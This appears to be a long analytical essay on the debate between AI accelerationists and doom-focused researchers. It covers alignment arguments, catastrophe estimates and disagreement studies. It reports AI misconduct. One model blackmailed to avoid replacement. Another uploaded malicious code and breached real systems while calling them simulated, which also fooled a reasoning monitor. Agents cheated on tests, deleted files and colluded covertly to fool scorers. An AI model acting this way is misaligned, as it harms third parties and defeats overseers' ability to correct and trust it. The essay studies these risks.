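The table compares four boosters with Verdon, Land and Yudkowsky. "Holds" means the person accepts the strong form of a premise, "in part" means they accept a weaker form, and "unclear" means the works listed do not establish whether they accept it.

| Person | Scaling leads to AGI | Intelligence confers decisive power | AI could improve itself explosively | The long-run future depends on this century | Sources |
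|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Unclear | In part | In part | In part | Andreessen; "Why AI Will Save the World" |
| Yann LeCun | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Unclear | Kantrowitz interview on scaling; Time interview on power; Fridman interview on gradual progress |
| David Sacks | Unclear | In part | Rejects | Unclear | August 2025 post on self-improvement; *America's AI Action Plan* on power |
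| Jensen Huang | In part | Unclear | Rejects | Unclear | January 2025 speech on scaling; No Priors interview on "God AI" |
| Guillaume Verdon | In part | In part | In part | In part | Manifold and Fridman interviews |
| Nick Land | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Rejects | *Meltdown*; *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | In part | Holds | Holds | Holds | 2021 essay on scaling; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* |

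Land's last entry is based on the strong form of the premise, that present *choices* will settle the future. He expects an enormous change soon but thinks people have no real choice. Huang's rejection of explosive self-improvement is inferred from his view that a "God AI" is extremely distant, because such an explosion could produce one much sooner.

None of the four boosters clearly accepts the strong form of any premise, so Torres's comparison of accelerationists and longtermists fits Verdon and parts of Andreessen's manifesto much better than it fits LeCun, Sacks or Huang.

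### How their claims have fared

The boosters' claims about what AI cannot do have held up worst. In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were correctly saying that the object would move. His error formula has held up no better, since models now write long mathematical proofs in which a single uncorrected mistake would ruin the result.

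LeCun can reply that these systems are no longer pure language models, since companies have added reinforcement learning, images, search and tools that check answers. That is true, but this defense makes his claim much less informative. If every successful addition counts as a departure from language models, no achievement could prove him wrong. His broader claim, that human-level AI needs some major new idea, remains open because models still do worse at work that nobody can quickly check.

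In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". METR's later findings at Anthropic make his claim look premature, though they do not prove that AGI is imminent. Sacks's observation that leading companies stay close together has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it.

Later evidence partly contradicts Andreessen's claim that AI has no more motives than a toaster. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, whether or not it wanted anything in the human sense. But LeCun's narrower claim survives, because neither that experiment nor Palisade's shutdown tests showed a general drive to dominate people.

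The boosters have a stronger case when they expect institutions to change slowly. A company may need to reorganize its work, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can make full use of a better model. Government can be even slower. More than two months after Trump's order, six of the 12 science projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

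However, slow adoption protects less against an intelligence explosion than against sudden unemployment. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals, banks or government departments to adopt it.

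## How hard is it to align a superintelligence?

Andreessen doubts that software can have goals of its own, so he thinks there is little to align. Most people who expect superintelligence think it would pursue goals at least in the sense that a chess program does. They disagree about how easily its developers could choose those goals.

Opinions vary widely. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a chart on which alignment might be trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo program, as hard as settling a famous open problem in computer science, or impossible. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reproduced the chart in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

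### Why pessimists expect failure

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* make overlapping arguments, which combine as follows:

1. Intelligence does not determine goals. A superintelligence will care about people only if its developers succeed in making it care.
2. Training rewards behavior. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, and developers cannot see which one it has learned.
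3. The AI therefore probably ends up with goals that differ somewhat from the intended ones.
4. A very powerful AI can find extreme ways of achieving its goals, so even a small difference may be disastrous.
5. Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, as instrumental convergence predicts.
6. Once the AI can overpower people, they cannot correct their mistakes, so they have to succeed on the first try.

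The first claim is that intelligence and goals can be separate, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. In a chess program, for example, one part searches through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as effectively for ways to lose.

Some philosophers object to the orthogonality thesis because they think a fully rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might become good without anyone's help. But a con artist can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it, and skill at planning does not seem to require caring about other people. Land rejects the thesis because he thinks intelligence has no real goal except more intelligence.

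The thesis is plausible, but people on both sides sometimes read too much into it. It describes which minds are possible, but not how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. To argue that this is likely, pessimists need their claim about training.

Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sex and sweet food, and later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Something similar could happen to an AI. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them. An AI that wants to please people and one that wants the button pressed will give the same answers in training, but they will behave very differently once they can press the button themselves.

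Bostrom added that an AI with bad goals might hide them. If it understood that developers retrain or delete systems that misbehave, it would behave well until it was strong enough to stop them. He called this change of behavior a *treacherous turn*. If he is right, good behavior is weaker evidence of good goals in a very capable AI, because that AI would know how to fake it.

The danger of small errors in an AI's goals depends on how many plans it considers. Suppose one plan in a thousand would score extremely well by the AI's slightly mistaken goals but would be a catastrophe for people. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. An AI that considers 10,000 plans will almost certainly find one and choose it because of its high score.

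Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, in that neither allows a second chance. Engineers can test parts on the ground, but they cannot climb aboard to repair a mistake after launch, and many probes have failed.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from slightly wrong goals to disaster. An AI that was mistaken about many things but reliably accepted correction would ask before acting on an extreme plan, and people could then fix its other mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would be very hard to build, because accepting correction conflicts with almost every other goal it might have. Developers would have to ensure that this one disposition persisted however capable the AI became.

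### Why optimists expect success

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made one of the fullest cases for optimism in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents can reward, punish and explain, but they cannot adjust a child's brain cells, and most children still grow up fairly decent. AI developers can read every parameter in a model, and their training algorithm calculates how to change each one to make the desired behavior more likely. They can also test thousands of copies, erase a model's memory of a test and start again from an earlier version.

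Belrose and Pope also think basic human values are easy to learn. Nearly every adult in a society has to understand them, and children pick them up within a few years, so they cannot be as complicated as advanced physics. They appear throughout a language model's training text, so the model should learn them before it is capable enough to deceive anyone. Secret plotting would take up computation without improving the model's answers, so training should tend to remove it.

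Pope replied separately to the comparison with evolution in an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behavior does not. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Human history looks like a precedent for this scenario, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft with almost unchanged brains. Pope attributed that leap to culture, since humans pass on what they have learned while most animals have to learn nearly everything afresh in each generation. He saw no reason to expect a similar leap in AI, because developers already give each model the accumulated knowledge of humanity.

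The physicist and AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that having access to a model's parameters does not mean understanding them. He also asked whether the argument would still hold if developers trained future AI very differently from today's language models. A further objection is that an AI could know what people value without sharing those values, just as a villain in a novel can explain them as well as a hero can. Belrose and Pope's argument requires training to produce an AI that acts on human values.

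Many optimists rely more on gradual correction than on any single training method. They expect each generation of AI to be only somewhat more capable than the last, so faults should appear while they are still fairly harmless. Airlines became safer this way, as investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the planes. Anthropic made one such correction in February 2026, when it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

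AI may also speed up the corrections. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents were asked to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public tests already measure. A superintelligence might have a fault for which nobody has written a test, and an intelligence explosion could leave little time to write one.

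The economic argument for optimism is that profit should push developers toward alignment, because customers want AI that does what they ask and a company whose agent tends to delete their files will lose business. This pressure is real, but customers punish only the failures they notice, and they also reward speed. Anthropic admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included opportunities to cheat. The company did stop to fix the problems, as optimists would predict, but competition and rapid growth had helped create them.

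Optimists also hope that many AI systems will restrain one another. Alignment researchers are most interested in a version where AI systems check each other's work. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* describes a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The hope is that exposing an opponent's lie is easier than telling one that survives scrutiny. But the judge may be unable to follow an argument between two systems far more intelligent than any human.

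### People who think alignment is unnecessary

Belrose and Pope expect alignment to succeed because developers have good tools and will use them. LeCun's view is fairly close to theirs. He wants engineers to give AI explicit objectives and safety limits, which he regards as ordinary engineering. Andreessen thinks the problem barely exists because software has no motives. Verdon trusts competition to favor useful AI and worries more about whoever gains the power to decide what "aligned" means. Land would not want AI to keep human goals even if developers could make it do so.

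These positions lead to different policies. Someone who thinks alignment is easy still has a reason to fund safety tests and to change their mind if the tests go badly. Experiments can also challenge Andreessen's claim about motives. But measuring how well models obey people could not persuade Land that obedience is desirable.

### How far good behavior carries over

The optimists' case depends on training carrying over to situations unlike those in the training data, since nobody can train a superintelligence on every decision it might face. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after the experiment in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer. They measured how often a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

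They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted temptation, but its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained it on new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The most encouraging result came from training on a much less similar set of examples, in which a human user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This matched the 1% result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of its behavior. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

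Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

It is unclear how much of this success would extend to a superintelligence. An AI model drafted the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%. The method therefore depends on a judge that can recognize a better answer. People can easily see that blackmail is wrong but might be unable to judge a superintelligence's plan for reorganizing an economy. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and describe aligning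 superintelligent AI as "still an unsolved problem".

In another experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents describing the intended behavior before the usual training on examples. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. This supports the pessimists' claim that examples of good behavior do not determine what a model values. But it also gives developers a way to influence those values, as Belrose and Pope would expect.

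By December Anthropic was describing its own methods more cautiously. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, had found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the results from May, when some training carried over well and some hardly at all. Developers therefore cannot assume a new method will carry over until they have tested it in very different situations, and with a superintelligence some of those situations may be too dangerous to test.

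### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic had applied the broader training to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, so the later models that attacked real organizations had presumably received it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. A contractor had given Claude models a common cybersecurity exercise, which was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret data. The models were told they had no internet access, but the contractor had left the connection open by mistake.

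Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the program. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

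Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence but not the earlier events were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way that let it continue, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

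Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real, although it usually continued when the researchers reran the same situation.

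None of these models seems to have had a secret plan. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between models and no attempts to hide evidence. The incidents therefore seem to fit the pessimists' point about small errors much better than Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI waits for a chance to take over. A model that gives slightly too much weight to finishing an exercise can harm 15 strangers' computers, and a more powerful model with the same fault could do far more damage.

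The failure of Anthropic's tests may be more worrying than the misbehavior they missed. The company said its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehavior this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

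Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions during a test of its hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which it had internet access by design. These actions affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

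Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But before causing harm, the newer models always said that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Nobody knows how they would have acted on the real internet.

### Cheating

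*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the program that does the scoring. The security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents do this in early December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these rates:

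| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, without telling anyone.

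Small differences in the table may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. It suggests that AI can become more capable without cheating frequently, and that some developers are much better at preventing cheating than others.

A rate of 0.8% would still be high for a system with great power. An agent that faced 100 independent temptations like these would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. A model may also have a low rate because it is capable enough to do the task honestly, or because it recognized the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

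*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such habits will carry over to more serious settings. Anthropic has direct evidence that they can. In the research it described in August, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same cybersecurity simulations.

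This result partly supports the optimists, because it identifies a cause that developers can reduce. It also shows that training can teach a model more than its developers intended, as the pessimists expect. To prevent this, people or their tools have to detect when a model is cheating, which will become harder as models take on work that few people understand.

### Whether AI can keep other AI honest

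AI systems can restrain one another only if honest systems resist dishonest ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when honest and dishonest agents work together, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% cheated too.

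Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Of the agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a different task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheating.

Something similar had already happened outside Vaid's experiments. In July, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to fool a test's automatic scorer. Some of the agents in that test escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

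These agents shared a task and had no reason to oppose each other, so the results do not rule out that rival systems or dedicated monitors could improve safety. Developers could keep monitors apart from the agents they watch and reward the monitors for finding faults. But the results count against assuming that AI systems will be safe simply because there are many of them.

### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

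An AI risk advocate can point out that Mythos 5 attacked strangers' computers, and that a leading company's safety checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. An optimist can answer that the model had no plan to seize power, that its developer found the fault, and that newer models behaved better within months. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether methods that improve today's AI will keep working on AI that can outwit its testers, and the incident provides little evidence about that.

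Such incidents change few minds because both sides thought them likely. Suppose pessimists put the chance that some models would misbehave badly in 2026 at 90%, and optimists put it at 80%. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should, after seeing such misbehavior, give the pessimists' view a probability of about 53%. Strong evidence would have to be something that one side expected and the other did not.

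The most damaging evidence against the optimists would be a model that received the best available training, passed varied tests and still turned out to be hiding a goal of its own. Their case would also weaken if alignment methods that worked on several generations of models suddenly failed on a larger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations. But one limit it lists for this assessment is that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

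The pessimists' claim about training would look much weaker if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal activity and found the intended goals in each new generation. Good behavior would also be stronger evidence if a model could have gained power unobserved and had no sign that it was being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of these models was strong enough to win a fight with humanity. That is a fair point about the final danger, but if they accept no earlier evidence, they give the founders of Mechanize good reason to call their story unfalsifiable. Optimists have a similar problem if they treat every incident as a bug that developers will fix.

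Researchers may be able to get some of this evidence. Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may have come from better training, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. Researchers could suppress the internal activity that a model uses to detect tests and see whether its behavior gets worse. If its behavior stayed good, the optimists' trend would be more believable. If it got much worse, some of the apparent progress since Mythos 5 would not be real.

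## How far apart are their estimates of catastrophe, and why?

People who draw opposite lessons from the same alignment tests also give very different odds of disaster. In 2023 Verdon put the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", while lists of such estimates usually give Yudkowsky's as more than 95%. Several AI safety researchers published estimates between these two in autumn 2026.

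### Some stated probabilities

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon | 2023 | "Zero or near zero" | An AI catastrophe | Open-ended |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Uncertain | More than 95% | Human extinction | Open-ended |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Open-ended |
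| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI kills or enslaves people, or ends normal life in some other way | One year |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year |

Yudkowsky's estimate is the hardest to trace to a dated statement. The extinction forecast he published with Bensinger and colleagues applies only if researchers build superintelligence using methods similar to today's.

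Hubinger gave his estimate on X on September 9, in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague at Anthropic who had just resigned. Maxwell (2026) reproduces the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and that he thought "it is >10% within the next decade". Read literally, the figure might be the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, but Maxwell took it as the chance that AI does so. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later ones, because Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

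Irving, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in his 2026 essay for Time, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

News reports disagree about who gave the 20% estimate. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the sentence containing it from a post by Shlegeris, a safety researcher, about the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Five days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributed the same sentence to Christiano. Shlegeris is the more likely source because Wennerberg also describes a New York Times reporter's reply to his post.

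Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke to Patel as a private citizen. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. In a lecture that month, he compared the risk to "a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Wilkins presented this as the odds for the next year or so, but the quotation doesn't include a time frame. The two estimates are consistent because the higher one depends on reckless development.

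### Why the figures are hard to compare

Mowshowitz separates several events that people may mean by catastrophe, including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and the death of every person. An AI might take over and leave people alive, so someone could give takeover a 25% chance and extinction a 5% chance without contradiction. Shlegeris uses a still broader definition, which includes wars and the release of biological weapons.

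The time periods matter just as much. Hubinger and Christiano both mention 10%, but Hubinger is referring to the risk over a decade and Christiano to the risk over a year. If Christiano's yearly risk stayed at 10%, the risk over a decade would be about 65%. But either man may expect the risk to vary, so readers can't convert one estimate into the other without knowing when each expects the danger to peak.

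Some estimates also depend on an earlier event, such as researchers building superintelligence. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% if that happens, but thinks governments have an even chance of stopping researchers from building it. Their overall estimate is about 48%. Another person who is certain superintelligence will be built, and gives it a 48% chance of killing everyone, has the same p(doom) but is much more confident in alignment.

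It is also hard to know whether people mean the figures they give. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but express fear in private. Critics suspect that people overstate the danger in public instead. Wennerberg cites the technology writer Paris Marx, who considers the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful. Verdon's Beff Jezos persona was partly tactical, so his estimate of "zero or near zero" may overstate his confidence.

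### An eight-week attempt to close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute organized an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* carried a version in 2025.

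Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, not accelerationists, and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. Several found even their own low estimates alarming, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study is therefore good evidence about why careful forecasters disagree with AI risk advocates, but it does not explain why Verdon's estimate is near zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to keep the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By this definition, an AI dictatorship over billions of healthy people would not count.

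Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. These were the groups' median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
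| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's median fell by a fifth, but not entirely because of the debate. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

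The groups agreed closely about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Moderate disagreements on several such points can produce an enormous gap. As a simplified illustration, suppose both groups give a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100, and catastrophe then requires three more things: the AI develops dangerous goals, it is able to kill everyone, and society fails to stop it. If the worried group gives each of these a 60% chance, its total is about 19%:

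0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.19

If the sceptics give each an 11% chance, their total is about 0.12%:

0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0012

The totals differ by a factor of about 160, although the groups differ by a factor of only five or six on each step. Agreeing on one step would still leave the totals far apart. If everyone became certain that AI would develop dangerous goals, the sceptics' total would rise to only 1.1% and the worried group's to 32%.

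Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a certain piece of good news. If the news comes, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. At least half of the people in each group found a question roughly this informative.

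But a question that matters to one group may hardly affect the other. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One of the best questions for bringing their estimates closer was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the worried group would be reassured if it didn't. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

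Near-term economic effects and most advances in AI capabilities were weak cruxes, so the mathematical results that changed Patel's timeline in 2026 would probably have changed these participants' estimates of catastrophe much less.

Some of the gap came from general habits of thought. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while worried participants started from the fact that many large animals disappeared after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so their estimates were not fully independent.

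This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart AI experts or forecasters are in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. Repeating the study with the same people would now be useful, because the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory, and AI systems have since attacked real organizations during tests.

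### Reasons that guests gave on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the dispute without bringing anyone together. They used language models to analyze Lex Fridman's podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026, in four stages:

1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks. A third, GPT-4.1, combined their summaries.
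2. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the guest had left unspoken.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests, then asked whether one person could hold both. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the answer was no.
4. They looked for the specific premises that clashed and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

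The next table shows the average share of each kind of premise among a pair's premises and among its root disagreements. If guests disagreed equally often about every kind, the last two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual development lets engineers add safeguards | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
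| Factual | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is not science | About 5% | About 4% |

Guests stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them. Two-thirds of their root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and about one in nine was about values.

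In the appendix, Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen with Yudkowsky. Andreessen concludes that arguments for extinction by AI are unfounded speculation. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent, misaligned AI could deceive its operators and escape. The models found four disagreements, two of them roots:

- **Testability (factual).** Andreessen says the arguments offer no testable hypothesis. Yudkowsky describes a specific critical moment, when an AI becomes able to deceive its operators or get past security.
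- **Coherence (causal).** Andreessen thinks risk advocates contradict themselves by imagining an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow rules blindly. Yudkowsky explains how an AI could find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved.

In the models' analysis, the other two disagreements, over whether AI could plausibly kill everyone and over what counts as science, trace back to these roots. Koçak and colleagues conclude that part of the two men's disagreement is about what kind of claim should count as evidence.

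This seems right, but it makes the "factual" label doubtful. Whether a theory must be testable before anyone takes it seriously is a question about standards, and we can't answer it by looking up a fact. In a few unclear cases, Koçak and colleagues themselves classified disputes about valid grounds for belief as disputes about values. Yudkowsky's scenario is also only a partial answer to Andreessen, because it describes an escape without providing a way to test in advance whether one will happen.

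The two conclusions may be compatible. Yudkowsky's applies only if an AI is both misaligned and highly intelligent, and Andreessen could accept it while denying that anyone will build such an AI. They were not talking to each other, and a live conversation might have cleared this up.

### How far to trust the podcast results

Fridman chooses his guests, and people who enjoy three-hour conversations about AI do not represent everyone with an opinion on it. The conversations also span eight years, so the models might pair an optimist from 2018 with a pessimist from 2026, who could disagree only because AI had improved in the meantime.

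Two doctoral students checked the second stage of the work, in which the models turned summaries into arguments, and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. Their check did not cover the later labels, such as "causal" or "root", on which the percentages depend.

Unspoken values may be the most serious difficulty. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5% of value premises were implicit, so the models had to infer them. A model will probably infer that a guest wants humanity to survive, because nearly everyone does, and so might miss the rare guest who would accept AI successors in humanity's place. Koçak and colleagues reply that participants in the adversarial collaboration had weeks to bring out hidden values, yet still disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. But the sceptics in that collaboration also worried about extinction, so their debate could not show how far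 AI risk advocates and followers of Land disagree about values.

The optimists in the podcast study were also a mixed group. One of their most common arguments, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Those guests reject a premise that many accelerationists accept.

### What the two studies have in common

Both studies suggest that most people who argue about AI catastrophe have similar goals but make different predictions. They also found disagreement about what counts as good evidence. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis resembles the sceptical forecasters' distrust of long theoretical arguments.

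However, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how much an answer would change a person's probability estimate, while Koçak and colleagues counted clashes between premises. Causal disagreements made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, but they may account for more or less than 40.1% of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because one disagreement about whether society could stop a dangerous AI may matter more than a dozen minor ones.

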